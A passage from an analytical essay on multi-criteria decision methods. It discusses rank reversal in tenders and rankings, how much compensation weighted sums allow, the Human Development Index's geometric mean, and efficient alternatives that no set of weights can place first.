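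Stilger and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is very low, because buyers rarely disqualify a bid after announcing the result. Schotanus and colleagues reply that the main issue is instead whether a supplier with no chance of winning decides to bid, since that decision can determine which of two serious bidders gets the contract. Their argument is sound even if the rate is only a few per cent, but it doesn't support their statement that reversal "occurs" in a fifth of tenders.

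Both datasets have limits. All of Schotanus and colleagues' tenders are Dutch, and most come from one office. Stilger and colleagues applied formulas to bids that suppliers had written for other formulas, and the suppliers might have bid differently if they had known these would be used. Neither study could observe suppliers who considered bidding but decided not to.

Suppliers also have a reason to cheat because reversals can happen. Stilger and colleagues warn that a firm could submit a bid it doesn't expect to win, just to change the scores of a friendly competitor. In the example, B would benefit from persuading C to take part.

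### A court case and some national rules

Stilger and colleagues describe a reversal that reached the Dutch courts. A municipality ranked supplier A first, B second and C third under a relative formula. It rejected A after the first delivery because the product lacked a feature that A had promised. It then applied the formula to the two remaining bids, and C won. B sued and lost, then appealed. In 2012, the appeal court in Arnhem again found nothing wrong with the method or the reversal, since all the suppliers had known the formula. But it held that the municipality should have made clear beforehand whether it would promote the second-placed bidder or recalculate the scores if a supplier dropped out.

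The ruling treats reversal as a matter of disclosure, but some legislators have gone further. Schotanus and colleagues reported in 2022 that Portugal prohibited relative formulas in public procurement, while South Africa required one for price whenever buyers awarded contracts on several criteria. Almost all other countries allowed them. The Dutch buying office that supplied most of the data has since limited its use of relative formulas to exceptional cases.

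Relative formulas also make bids harder to prepare, because suppliers don't know the lowest price and so can't work out their price score in advance. Feffer and Tokarski (2026) prove a related result in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* for sellers with fixed quality scores. Under an absolute straight-line formula, a seller who knows how to bid at one price weight can adapt that strategy to another by shifting bids and costs. This generally fails under the formula that divides the lowest price by the seller's price, if the sellers' quality scores differ. A seller with a low quality score may have no chance at any price when the price weight is low, but can win when the weight is higher, and the other sellers then have to take that into account.

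### Can a new option justify the change?

Thomas Saaty, who devised the analytic hierarchy process, held that some reversals are legitimate. The original version of that method divides scores by their total, and critics showed in the 1980s that adding an option could reverse the method's rankings. Saaty and Vargas replied that a change in the set of alternatives may change the context of the decision, according to the summary in Mazurek and Calvo's *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025).

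Saaty (2003), in *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, gives the example of a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats but buys the other when she finds that the shop has many copies of the first. If she were choosing between two computers, the number of copies wouldn't matter to her. Saaty concludes that the decision maker should choose whether the number of copies matters, and should divide the scores by their total if it does and by the best score if it doesn't.

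The hat example describes a reasonable preference, but it doesn't justify letting a scaling formula decide when to penalise duplicates. Dividing by the total penalised candidate A for having a double, and it would do the same to a computer. The shopper wants a hat that few others will wear, and the table can include that as a criterion. Saaty objects that the number of copies is not a property of any one alternative. But a hat's popularity in the town is a fact about the hat, and it doesn't depend on which other hats the shopper has listed.

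A new option can also bring information about what is achievable. Someone who sees a good flat at a low rent may realise that the other flats are overpriced. This argument doesn't fit the shortlist, because the panel knew as much about D and E after rejecting them as before. It doesn't fit the Shanghai ranking very well either, because if Zhejiang publishes more papers, readers learn something about Zhejiang but hardly anything about whether Tsinghua is better than a university in Switzerland.

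The tender is the most plausible case, because the buyer might learn something about the market from C's low price. If so, the buyer should probably become less willing to pay an extra €25,000 for B's higher quality. Dividing the lowest price by each price has the opposite effect, because it makes B's higher price count for less. The straight-line version changes the scores in the right direction, but the size of the change depends on how cheap C is, not on what the buyer has learned.

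In an additive value function, adding a third alternative can't change the order of two others, because each alternative's value depends only on its own levels of the criteria. A buyer whose preference between A and B really depends on C therefore doesn't have an additive value function over price and quality, and should add a criterion or use another method. If C only changes the buyer's opinion about how much quality is worth, the buyer can revise the weights and explain why.

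### Why fixed reference points prevent reversals

Reversals of this kind disappear if the endpoints of each scale don't depend on the alternatives. Suppose the analyst fixes the weights and, for each criterion, the function that turns raw scores into normalised ones. The total S(X) of an alternative X then depends only on X's own raw scores. The same is true of Y, so the difference S(X) − S(Y) doesn't depend on any third alternative Z. Adding, removing or altering Z therefore can't change the order of X and Y.

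The proof holds only if the weights are fixed as well as the scales. If the analyst calculates the weights from the spread of the scores, adding an alternative can reverse the order of two others even when the endpoints of the scales stay the same.

New alternatives may fall outside the endpoints. The analyst can let their scores go above 1 or below 0, which keeps the exchange rates the same throughout. The analyst can also cap the scores at 0 and 1. Capping also prevents reversals, because a capped score still depends only on the alternative's own raw score, but improvement beyond the cap doesn't raise the score.

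Saaty shows the effect of keeping the maxima from the original table when adding an option. An analyst first compares options A and B on efficiency and cost, which have equal weights, with higher scores better on both. The analyst then adds option C.

| Option | Efficiency | Cost | A and B only | With C, new maxima | With C, original maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
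| B | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 0.125 | – | 0.56 | 1.06 |

B overtakes A and wins if the maxima are recalculated with C included, whereas keeping the original maxima leaves A ahead of B and makes C the winner. But the original maxima depend on which options happened to come first. If C had been in the table from the start, the analyst would have fixed the maximum for efficiency at 2, and B would have stayed ahead of A even after C was withdrawn. Keeping the scale fixed makes the ranking stable, but the ranking is right only if the weights match that scale.

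### Who should choose the reference points

In a tender, the buyer must choose the reference points before seeing the bids. Some formulas that Stilger and colleagues collected require a reference price or a price range. A buyer who knows little about the market may pick a poor range. Schotanus and colleagues would allow relative formulas in exceptional cases where the buyer has little information about prices and the weight of price is very low or very high.

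The buyer can avoid guessing the range by setting a price for each quality mark. In the earlier example, B costs €25,000 more than A and has 18 more quality marks. B should beat A if the buyer values a mark at more than about €1,390, and A should beat B if the value is lower, whether or not C bids. Announcing the value in advance also lets suppliers check whether an improvement is worth its cost. Deciding what a mark is worth is difficult, but a relative formula also implies a value, which depends on the lowest bid.

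A ranking has no single buyer, so its publisher has to choose the scale. Billaut and colleagues suggest one that doesn't change every year. The Shanghai ranking could, for example, keep the best scores from one base year, much as the Human Development Index uses fixed bounds. Universities might then score above 100 as publication counts grow, and the publisher would have to update the scale from time to time. Each update could change the exchange rates, but the publisher could announce it and adjust the weights to compensate. At present, the rates can change every August without any decision by the publisher.

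### Is simple additive weighting immune?

Simple additive weighting doesn't cause rank reversal when the scores come from fixed scales and the weights are fixed too, but some of the literature omits these conditions. Ciardiello and Genovese (2023), in *A comparison between TOPSIS and SAW methods*, state that rank reversal affects TOPSIS, a method that ranks alternatives by their distance from an ideal one and a worst one, but not simple additive weighting. This is false for the procedure they describe, because they list max scaling and min-max scaling among the ways to prepare the scores for either method, and Pavličić's shortlist shows a reversal under simple additive weighting with max scaling.

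This condition also helps to explain why simple additive weighting was one of the two best methods when *Multi-attribute decision making* (1998) used simulations to test for rank reversal. Schotanus and colleagues note that these simulations used randomly generated scores and didn't combine the weighted sum with relative scoring, so they provide little evidence about tenders.

Mazurek and Calvo include simple additive weighting among the methods that can reverse rankings, and they correctly attribute the reversals to scaling by the full set of alternatives. But they recommend max scaling as a remedy, treating it as independent of the set. Max scaling protects against new alternatives that copy an existing one or are dominated by one, because these can't raise a maximum, but not against a candidate like E, who had the best score on one criterion and still came last.

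## What compensation is, and how much a sum allows

Fixed scales and weights stop the exchange rates from shifting, but a flat's size can still make up for its noise. This is compensation: good scores on some criteria offset a poor score on another. Many critics of additive scoring think it allows too much compensation. In *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019) repeat Munda's example of a sustainability index in which cleaner air makes up for a loss of drinking water. How much compensation a sum allows depends on the weights and the scales.

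### Three claims about offsetting

People who call a method compensatory may mean any of three things:

1. Offsets exist: a gain on one criterion can make up for at least some losses on another.
2. The exchange rate is constant: each unit lost needs the same gain elsewhere, whatever the scores were to begin with.
3. The offset is unlimited: no loss is too large for a gain elsewhere to make up for it.

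A weighted sum of straight-line scores always has the first two properties. It has the third only if the scores can rise without limit.

Conversely, enough money can make up for any loss of free time even when the exchange rate in pounds varies with the salary. For the job seeker in the section on preferences, salary and free time have equal weights, and the salary score rises by 0.5 with each doubling, reaching 1 at £80,000. If the scale continues above 1, someone on £80,000 with the best possible free time would give up all of it for a salary of £320,000. If the analyst caps the salary score at 1, a raise above £80,000 does not make up for any loss of free time.

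### When the other criteria run out

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1. A fall from 1 to 0 on a criterion with weight w lowers the total by w. The other criteria can add at most 1 − w, if they all rise from 0 to 1. They can therefore make up for the whole fall only if w is at most one half.

With the flat hunter's weights of 0.6 for size and 0.4 for quiet, the largest flat with the worst noise scores 0.6, and the smallest flat with perfect quiet scores 0.4. Going from the worst noise to perfect quiet makes up for only two-thirds of the range in size.

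There is usually less room than this, because the other scores are seldom at 0 when the loss occurs. If a criterion has a weight of 0.3 and an alternative already scores 0.8 on all the others, raising those scores to 1 adds only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the sum. That offsets a fall of 0.47 on the first criterion, a little under half its range.

The limit comes from the endpoints of the scales, so it needn't match anyone's view of what is intolerable. It also barely restricts compensation for criteria with small weights. If drinking water has a weight of 0.1 in an index, a country with the worst score for water and the best for everything else scores 0.9. Raising the weight would penalise that country more, but it would also make small differences between good water supplies count for more, because the exchange rate between criteria is the same at every level. A scoring curve that is steep for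 dangerous water and flat for clean water would reflect the danger better, and the scores could still be added.

### Non-compensatory preferences

At the other extreme, preferences are non-compensatory, and the size of a lead on a criterion doesn't matter. Fishburn and Charles Plott independently proposed a definition of such preferences in the 1970s, and Bouyssou examined it further in 1986. As Greco and colleagues state it, the order of two alternatives depends only on which criteria favour the first and which favour the second.

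Two choices between flats, scored from 0 to 10, show how much this rules out:

| Choice | First flat | Second flat | Weighted totals (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size 6, quiet 3 | size 5, quiet 9 | 4.8 and 6.6 |
| 2 | size 9, quiet 3 | size 3, quiet 4 | 6.6 and 3.4 |

In both choices, the first flat is larger and the second is quieter. Someone with non-compensatory preferences must therefore choose the larger flat both times, choose the quieter one both times or be indifferent both times. The weighted sum favours the quieter flat in the first choice and the larger one in the second.

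The purest case is lexicographic choice, which ranks alternatives the way a dictionary orders words. The person compares alternatives on the most important criterion and uses each later criterion only to break a remaining tie. If size comes first, a flat that scores 6 for size beats one that scores 5, however noisy it is.

Fishburn and Plott each proved that, under mild assumptions, lexicographic order is the only non-compensatory rule that gives a complete and transitive ranking. A rule that prefers the flat with the higher score on more criteria, for example, may not be transitive. Suppose flat P scores 3, 1 and 2 on three criteria, Q scores 2, 3 and 1, and R scores 1, 2 and 3. P beats Q on two criteria, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two.

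Greco and colleagues find this result too restrictive for composite indices, which are meant to reflect all their components. They relax the definition to admit the Borda score, which gives a country one point for each other country it beats on each criterion. The Borda score always produces a ranking, but it does not meet the original definition. If ten countries lie between two others on a criterion, the higher of the two scores eleven more points on it than the lower. A large lead can therefore count for more than a small one, and the result depends on where other countries place.

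Non-compensatory rules don't necessarily protect against very bad scores, although critics of sums often recommend them for this purpose. Suppose one country scores 0.6 on four criteria and 0 for drinking water, while another scores 0.5 on all five. With equal weights, the sum puts the second country ahead by 0.50 to 0.48. Counting the criteria on which each country scores higher puts the first ahead by four to one, because having no safe water counts the same as having slightly worse water.

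### The Human Development Index

Some rules fall between these extremes: the size of a lead matters, but a low score is harder to offset than under a sum. The Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, moved from a sum to such a rule in 2010. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the index since 1990. *The HDI 2010*, a review by UNDP staff (Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, 2011), attributes the index's popularity to the simplicity of averaging three achievements.

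UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the current calculation. Each score runs from 0 to 1 between fixed bounds:

Health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ (85 − 20)

Education = the average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (mean years of schooling ÷ 15)

Income = (ln Y − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Here Y is national income per head in dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries, and ln is the natural logarithm. Expected years are those a child starting school can look forward to, and mean years are those that adults have completed. Before 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, and since then it has been the geometric mean:

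Old index = (Health + Education + Income) ÷ 3

New index = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

UNDP also changed the education measures, the income measure and the bounds in 2010, so a fair comparison of the two means applies both to the same scores. Benin's 2023 scores were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, and their arithmetic mean is 0.525. The gap of 0.010 is small, but it is ten times the rise in the global index in 2025, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts at 0.001.

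Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean lowers a country's result more when its scores are more uneven. A country with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.667 under the old rule and about 0.545 under the new one. A country with 0.6 on all three gets 0.6 under both, so it moves from behind the uneven country to ahead of it. The uneven country could not regain the lead by improving its other two scores, because even with both at the maximum of 1, its geometric mean would be only 0.585. Its arithmetic mean would then be 0.733.

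UNDP still uses the arithmetic mean within the education score, although the 2010 version used the geometric mean. One mean year of schooling is therefore always worth 1.2 expected years. UNDP defends this by arguing that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school.

### Degrees of compensation

The two means belong to a larger family. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, writes it with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one score can more easily replace another:

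Index = [(Health^r + Education^r + Income^r) ÷ 3]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows the formula's results for the country that scores 0.2 on health and 0.9 on both education and income. The last column gives the number of points of income needed to make up for each point of health lost, when the loss is very small.

| σ | Rule | Index | Income points per health point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Arithmetic mean | 0.667 | 1 |
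| 2 | – | 0.611 | 2.1 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.545 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 0.415 | 20.3 |
| 0 | Lowest score | 0.200 | No amount is enough |

The balanced country, which scores 0.6 on every criterion, overtakes this one at some point as σ falls from 2 to 1. None of the rules with a positive σ is non-compensatory in Fishburn's sense, because the size of a country's lead on a criterion still affects the result.

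An index maker who lowers σ to penalise imbalance also changes the exchange rate between every pair of unequal scores. The rate in the last column is (0.9 ÷ 0.2)^(1/σ). If the two scores were equal, the rate would be 1 whatever the value of σ. A reason for wanting less compensation therefore does not by itself justify a rate of 4.5 rather than 2.1 or 20.3.

### A small effect on ranks

The new formula hardly changed the order of countries. The Spearman rank correlation between the two versions is 0.999, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The index's components are correlated, which makes profiles as uneven as 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 rare. This correlation is also why the index's weights matter so little.

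The order does change for some countries with adjacent ranks. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) ranks Türkiye 51st with 0.853 and Kuwait 52nd with 0.852. Kuwait has a longer life expectancy and a higher income than Türkiye, but its adults average only 7.6 years of schooling.

| | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.854 | 0.853 |
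| Kuwait | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.861 | 0.852 |

With the arithmetic mean, Kuwait would be ahead.

Similar rankings don't show that the two formulas are interchangeable. A government may use the index to judge whether a policy would promote development, and the answer then depends on how the index trades years of life against money.

### What a year of life is worth

The old index is often described as treating its three components as perfect substitutes. This was true of the scores but not of dollars, as Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, points out in a footnote, because income entered as a logarithm. With today's bounds, the arithmetic mean would make a year of life expectancy worth

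Y × (ln 75,000 − ln 100) ÷ 65

or about 10% of income per head. That is around $390 in Benin and $5,770 in Kuwait. The exchange rate is a constant share of income, but in dollars it is almost fifteen times higher in Kuwait.

Under the geometric mean, equal percentage changes in two scores have equal effects, so the value of a year becomes

value under the arithmetic mean × (income score ÷ health score)

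For Benin, the ratio of the scores is 0.88, and the value of a year falls to about $340. For Kuwait, the ratio is 1.03, and the value rises to about $5,940. Both changes are modest, but the ratio can be tiny for a country whose income is close to the lower bound.

Zimbabwe was such a country in 2010. Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated that an extra year of life there was worth $0.51 in the new index, less than 0.3% of income per head. The next lowest figure was $5.51, for Liberia, and in the richest countries a year was worth about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries in the index.

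*Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) reports that the lower bound for income was then $163 and Zimbabwe's income per head was $176. Its income score was therefore about 0.01. With the same bounds, the arithmetic mean would have valued a year of life at roughly $18. Keeping the geometric mean but lowering the bound to $100 would have raised the value from $0.51 to nearly $4. Most of the drop therefore came from multiplying by a score close to zero, and the choice of lower bound made it worse.

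Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found the opposite problem with schooling. The new index valued an extra year of it at many times its economic return.

### Capabilities or welfare?

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied that critics had misread these figures. The index measures capabilities, meaning the conditions people have for pursuing a life they find worthwhile, rather than welfare. Its exchange rates therefore show how much health and income each contribute to capabilities, not what a year of life is worth. Once people have food, shelter and clothing, more income adds little, so it takes a great deal of money in a rich country to match the contribution of one year of life.

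Rodríguez also gave a reason for reducing substitutability. After an HIV epidemic, a country ought to put more emphasis on health than before, but perfect substitution rules this out. With the geometric mean, however, if life expectancy falls from 60 to 45 and income stays the same, the dollar value of a year of life rises by 60%.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion asked why Rodríguez cared how much substitution the index allowed if its trade-offs were irrelevant. The reply is strong because substitution describes how the exchange rate changes. Calling the index a measure of capabilities would still leave UNDP with a different claim to defend, that 52 cents a year did more for the capabilities of an average Zimbabwean than another year of life.

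Diminishing returns to income explain only part of the gap between countries in the value of a year of life. Ravallion found that a year was valued over 17,000 times more highly in the richest country than in the poorest, while average income was 460 times higher. Taking the logarithm of income would, by itself, have made these two ratios equal. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the geometric mean.

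The HIV argument also counts against the index in Zimbabwe's case. The geometric mean gives the most emphasis to the lowest score, which in Zimbabwe was income, even though people's lives were short. Income and life expectancy have no common unit, so which score is lower depends on the bounds used to scale them.

Ravallion and Rodríguez both thought the old formula's perfect substitution allowed too much compensation, but they disagreed about what should replace it. Ravallion preferred an index by Satya Chakravarty that adds three terms, each with diminishing returns. Rodríguez objected that this proposal dropped the special treatment of income without an ethical reason.

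### Does a year count for less in a poor country?

Anand wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean, for a different reason. An extra year of life added the same amount to any country's index under the old formula, but under the new one it adds more where people are richer and better educated. At 2023 levels, a year adds about 0.0042 to Benin's index and 0.0047 to Kuwait's, while under the arithmetic mean it would add 0.0051 to both. Anand thinks this contradicts the principle that everyone has an equal claim to life.

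Fleurbaey answers that the objection confuses how much a country benefits with how much priority it should have. Anyone offered an extra year of life would rather spend it with the income and education of Italy than with those of Zimbabwe, so a year should add more to Italy's index. This would justify saving lives in Italy first only if the goal were to maximise the plain sum of the national indices, and most people think worse-off countries deserve extra weight.

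A calculation supports Fleurbaey. Suppose a world index adds up the logarithms of the national ones, which rewards raising a low index more than raising a high one. An extra year of life expectancy then adds 1 ÷ (3 × (life expectancy − 20)) to the world index, whatever the country's income and schooling. A year counts for about one and a half times as much in Benin as in Kuwait, so the national index can be multiplicative without making lives in poor countries a lower priority. Fleurbaey concedes that UNDP publishes only the national figures, so readers may take the list for a judgement about priorities.

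The answer does not resolve Ravallion's objection. Converting the index to logarithms changes how much it rises, which is Anand's concern. It does not change which combinations of income and life expectancy score equally within one country, which is Ravallion's concern, so Zimbabwe's 52 cents would still outweigh a year of life.

### What a zero has to mean

The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. Anand gives the example of a country with scores of 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income. Raising health to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at 0. UNDP had said in 2010 that the new formula would keep changes in any dimension from going unnoticed.

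Countries near zero have almost the same problem. In 2010 Zimbabwe had the lowest index in the world, at 0.14, and the Democratic Republic of Congo had the next lowest, at 0.24. To close that gap through health alone, Zimbabwe would have needed a health score about five times as high, which Ravallion calculated would require a life expectancy of 154 years.

Fleurbaey accepts that nothing can make up for a true catastrophe, such as an income too low to survive on. But the zero point must then be the level at which the other dimensions stop mattering. Fleurbaey doubts that having no formal schooling is such a level, since some people who can't read have full lives, and suggests setting the zero below no schooling to allow for what families teach.

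The current bounds don't fully meet this standard. UNDP sets the minimum for life expectancy at 20 because no country had a lower figure in the twentieth century. It sets the minimum for schooling at 0 because societies can subsist without formal education, which suggests that a country with none should score above zero overall. The upper bounds also limit compensation. Nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, had incomes per head above the $75,000 maximum in 2023, so further income growth could not make up for a fall in their life expectancy.

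Returning to the arithmetic mean would make the zero points much less important, but the bounds would still determine how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another. Anand suggests a range of 40 to 90 years for life expectancy. Under the arithmetic mean, each year would then count for 30% more than it would with the present range of 20 to 85.

UNDP gives reasons for each bound and for the logarithm, but doesn't state the resulting exchange rates. It could publish the implied value of a year of life for each country, so readers could judge whether it was reasonable. Fleurbaey would also ask people how they would trade length of life, education and income in their own lives, and use the answers to set both the weights and the degree of compensation.

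## Balanced alternatives that no set of weights can put first

A decision maker who dislikes the result of a weighted sum can usually change which alternative ranks first by changing the weights. But some efficient alternatives cannot rank first under any weights, and these often have moderate scores on every criterion.

### An all-rounder that always loses

Billaut and colleagues take an example from a book that Bouyssou and others published in 2000. Alternative a scores 5 on the first criterion and 19 on the second, b scores 20 and 4, and c scores 11 and 11. Higher scores are better, and all three alternatives are efficient. If the first criterion has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are

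a: 5w + 19(1 − w) = 19 − 14w

b: 20w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 16w

c: 11w + 11(1 − w) = 11

For c to beat a, w must be above 4/7, or about 0.57. For c to beat b, w must be below 7/16, or about 0.44. No weight meets both conditions, so c never comes first. (Billaut and colleagues give the first bound as 8/15, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

| Weight of criterion 1 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
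| 0.3 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 9.2 | 15.2 | 11 |

When w is between 0.44 and 0.57, c comes last. This range includes equal weights, which someone who wanted a balanced alternative might well choose.

Max scaling and min-max scaling don't help either, because they only amount to a change of weights.

### Below the line

On a chart of the two scores, a and b lie on the straight line where the scores add up to 24. The scores of c add up to 22, so c lies below that line. Tofallis describes a weighted sum as a straight line that moves towards the origin until it touches an alternative. Whatever the weights, the moving line reaches a or b before c.

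The midpoint between a and b, at (12.5, 11.5), dominates c. For any positive weights, the midpoint's total is the average of a's total and b's. Since c's total is below this average, it is below at least one of the two. The same argument works with more criteria and more alternatives. If some weighted average of other alternatives dominates an alternative, no positive weights can put that alternative first. Conversely, if no such average dominates it, some set of positive weights puts it first or equal first.

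If the alternatives are flats, the midpoint isn't an available option, because a tenant can't rent half of each. But a buyer who can order half the goods from one supplier and half from another may have that option. In that case c is no longer efficient, and the buyer has no reason to regret that it can't come first.

Unbalanced alternatives can also have this problem, and not all balanced ones do. An alternative at (6, 17) would be almost as lopsided as a, but it too would lie below the line and could never come first. A balanced alternative at (13, 13) would come first with equal weights.

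### Supported and unsupported alternatives

An efficient alternative is called supported if some set of positive weights puts it first, alone or tied. It is unsupported if no set of weights does so, even with zero weights allowed. In the example, a and b are supported and c is unsupported.

Authors disagree about alternatives that come first only when a criterion has no weight. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, call them weakly supported. Suppose three alternatives score (10, 0, 5), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 4) on three criteria. The last is efficient, and it ties for first place if the first two criteria have equal weights and the third has none. Any positive weight on the third criterion puts it behind at least one of the others.

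### Korhonen's partners

The best-known illustration comes from the decision analyst Pekka Korhonen. In the version Wierzbicki (2007) gives in *Reference Point Approaches and Objective Ranking*, someone is choosing a life partner by sex appeal and intelligence. One candidate scores 100 and 0, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 on both. If the weights sum to 1, the third candidate's total is always 45. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so one of the other candidates always gets at least 50.

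Korhonen never published the example but used it in discussions, with "ability to cook" as the second criterion. In *Examples of Objectified Multiple Criteria Ranking in the Selection of Infrastructural Projects*, Klimasara and Wierzbicki (2018) retell it with different scores and conclude that methods based on weighted sums "should never be applied in serious problems".

The example shows only that anyone who prefers the third candidate has preferences that a sum of these scores can't represent, which doesn't justify such a general ban. Many people probably would prefer that candidate, since a score of 0 for intelligence sounds disastrous, but serious problems need not involve such extreme scores. In Klimasara and Wierzbicki's own first case, a choice between five designs for a block of flats, an additive method and their non-linear rule ranked the same design first and differed only in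 the order of second and third place.

### The Polish tenders

Polish legislators required public bodies to publish their criteria and weights before a tender. According to Wierzbicki, buyers soon found that they had to choose either the cheapest offer, which was also the worst, or the best one, which was also the most expensive. Some responded by imposing strict side conditions on bids. Others added vague criteria, such as "degree of satisfaction", which made tenders less transparent and created an opening for corruption.

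Wierzbicki cites no tenders, figures or studies for this account, and doesn't name the law. Tofallis repeats the account, citing only Wierzbicki. Some buyers plausibly had this experience, but no evidence shows how many did or whether unsupported bids were the reason.

The cheap and poor offers may have another explanation. In *Wielokryterialny wybór wykonawców w zamówieniach publicznych*, an article on choosing contractors in Polish procurement, Jadczak complains that too few tenders use more than one criterion. If price is the only criterion, the cheapest bid wins, and the geometry of weighted sums plays no part in the result.

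Publishing the weights doesn't force buyers to choose an extreme either. On a plot of price score against quality score, a middling bid can win if it lies above the line between the cheapest bid and the highest-quality one. The price formula may make this harder. Suppose three bids cost €100,000, €150,000 and €200,000 and have quality marks of 0, 50 and 100. With a straight-line price score, the middle bid lies exactly on the line and can tie for first place. If the buyer divides the lowest price by each price, the price scores are 1, 0.67 and 0.5. The middle bid would need 0.75 to reach the line, so it can't win at any weights.

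### How common unsupported alternatives are

The problem often arises with only three alternatives. Suppose their scores on two criteria are independent and random, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, and all three alternatives turn out to be efficient. The middle one is then unsupported half the time. This is because replacing each score x by 10 − x rotates the chart by half a turn, which keeps all three efficient but moves the middle one to the other side of the line joining the other two. Both positions are therefore equally likely. In real tables, the proportion depends on how the scores are related.

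Researchers have mostly studied much larger problems, in which each alternative is a combination of many smaller choices. An alternative might be a set of projects that fits within a budget (a knapsack problem) or a way of matching workers to jobs (an assignment problem). Könen and Stiglmayr report that unsupported alternatives typically outnumber supported ones in such problems, citing a 1998 study by Visée and colleagues.

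The supported alternatives may still fairly represent what is available. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, tested this on knapsack and assignment problems. Most efficient alternatives were unsupported, but the supported ones almost always represented the whole efficient set well. Könen and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, found the same for network flows, as long as they kept all the supported alternatives. When they kept only those at the corners of the frontier, the representation was poor if the network's links had large capacities.

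These results are reassuring for an engineer surveying thousands of designs, because any unsupported design will usually have a supported one close to it. They are less reassuring for a buyer with five bids, because the supported bid nearest to an unsupported one may still be very different from it.

Weighted sums can also explore supported alternatives poorly. Engineers often run an optimisation program with many different weights to trace out the efficient set. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why this can miss stretches of the set if the frontier curves inwards, and why evenly spaced weights needn't give evenly spaced designs when it bulges outwards. For example, a nearly straight frontier might have a second score of 1 − x^1.1, where x is the first score and runs from 0 to 1. All the designs with x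 between 0.1 and 0.9 then correspond to weights between 0.47 and 0.52 on the first criterion. An engineer who tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on would find only one of these designs.

A similar thing happens in an example from Wierzbicki (2008), in *The problem of objective ranking*, which compares six divisions of a company using figures altered for privacy. Four of the divisions are efficient:

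| Division | Profit (% of revenue) | Market share (%) | Internal trade (%) | Local image (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 23 | 40 | 34 | 60 |
| China | 16 | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| Dubai | 35 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Central Europe | 18 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

Wierzbicki's own rule, which depends mainly on each division's worst score, puts the Brazilian division first. A weighted sum with min-max scaling and equal weights puts the Chinese division first, by 0.75 to 0.64. The Brazilian division is supported, meaning that some set of weights puts it first, but only if profit has between about 42% and 49% of the weight and the other weights are also suitable.

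### Is this a fault?

Billaut and colleagues argue that every efficient alternative is potentially interesting, so a good method should be able to put any of them first with suitable parameters. The weighted sum cannot put some of them first, and whether this matters depends on how much of one criterion the decision maker would give up to gain more of another.

Moving from c to a gives up 6 units of the first criterion for 8 of the second, so someone who prefers c to a must value a unit of the first at more than 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33, units of the second. Moving from c to b gains 9 units of the first and gives up 7 of the second, so someone who also prefers c to b must value a unit of the first at less than 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, units of the second.

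A person with a constant exchange rate can't do both, so c shouldn't come first. For example, if the criteria are the revenues in euros from two products, a and b each bring in 24 and c only 22. Preferring c merely because its revenue is evenly divided would be a mistake.

The preference for c makes sense if the exchange rate between the criteria changes. A person might value gains on the first criterion highly between 5 and 11, and much less between 11 and 20. A sum of straight-line scores cannot represent these diminishing returns, so asking the person to reconsider the weights will not help.

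### Curved functions can reach every efficient alternative

The analyst can keep the sum but replace the linear value functions with curved ones. With equal weights, adding the square roots of the two scores gives 6.63 for c, 6.59 for a and 6.47 for b, so c ranks first.

Some additive value function can put any efficient alternative first in a finite table. Call the alternative e, and let eᵢ be its score on criterion i. Define the function for each criterion as

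vᵢ(x) = x − eᵢ if x is at least eᵢ

vᵢ(x) = K(x − eᵢ) if x is below eᵢ

where K is a large number. The function rises steeply up to e's score and more gently after that. The total for e is 0. Any alternative with different scores must be worse than e on at least one criterion, because otherwise it would dominate e. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference between two scores on any criterion, and D the largest. With n criteria, the other alternative loses at least Kδ where it is worse and gains at most (n − 1)D elsewhere. If K is greater than (n − 1)D ÷ δ, its total is negative and e comes first.

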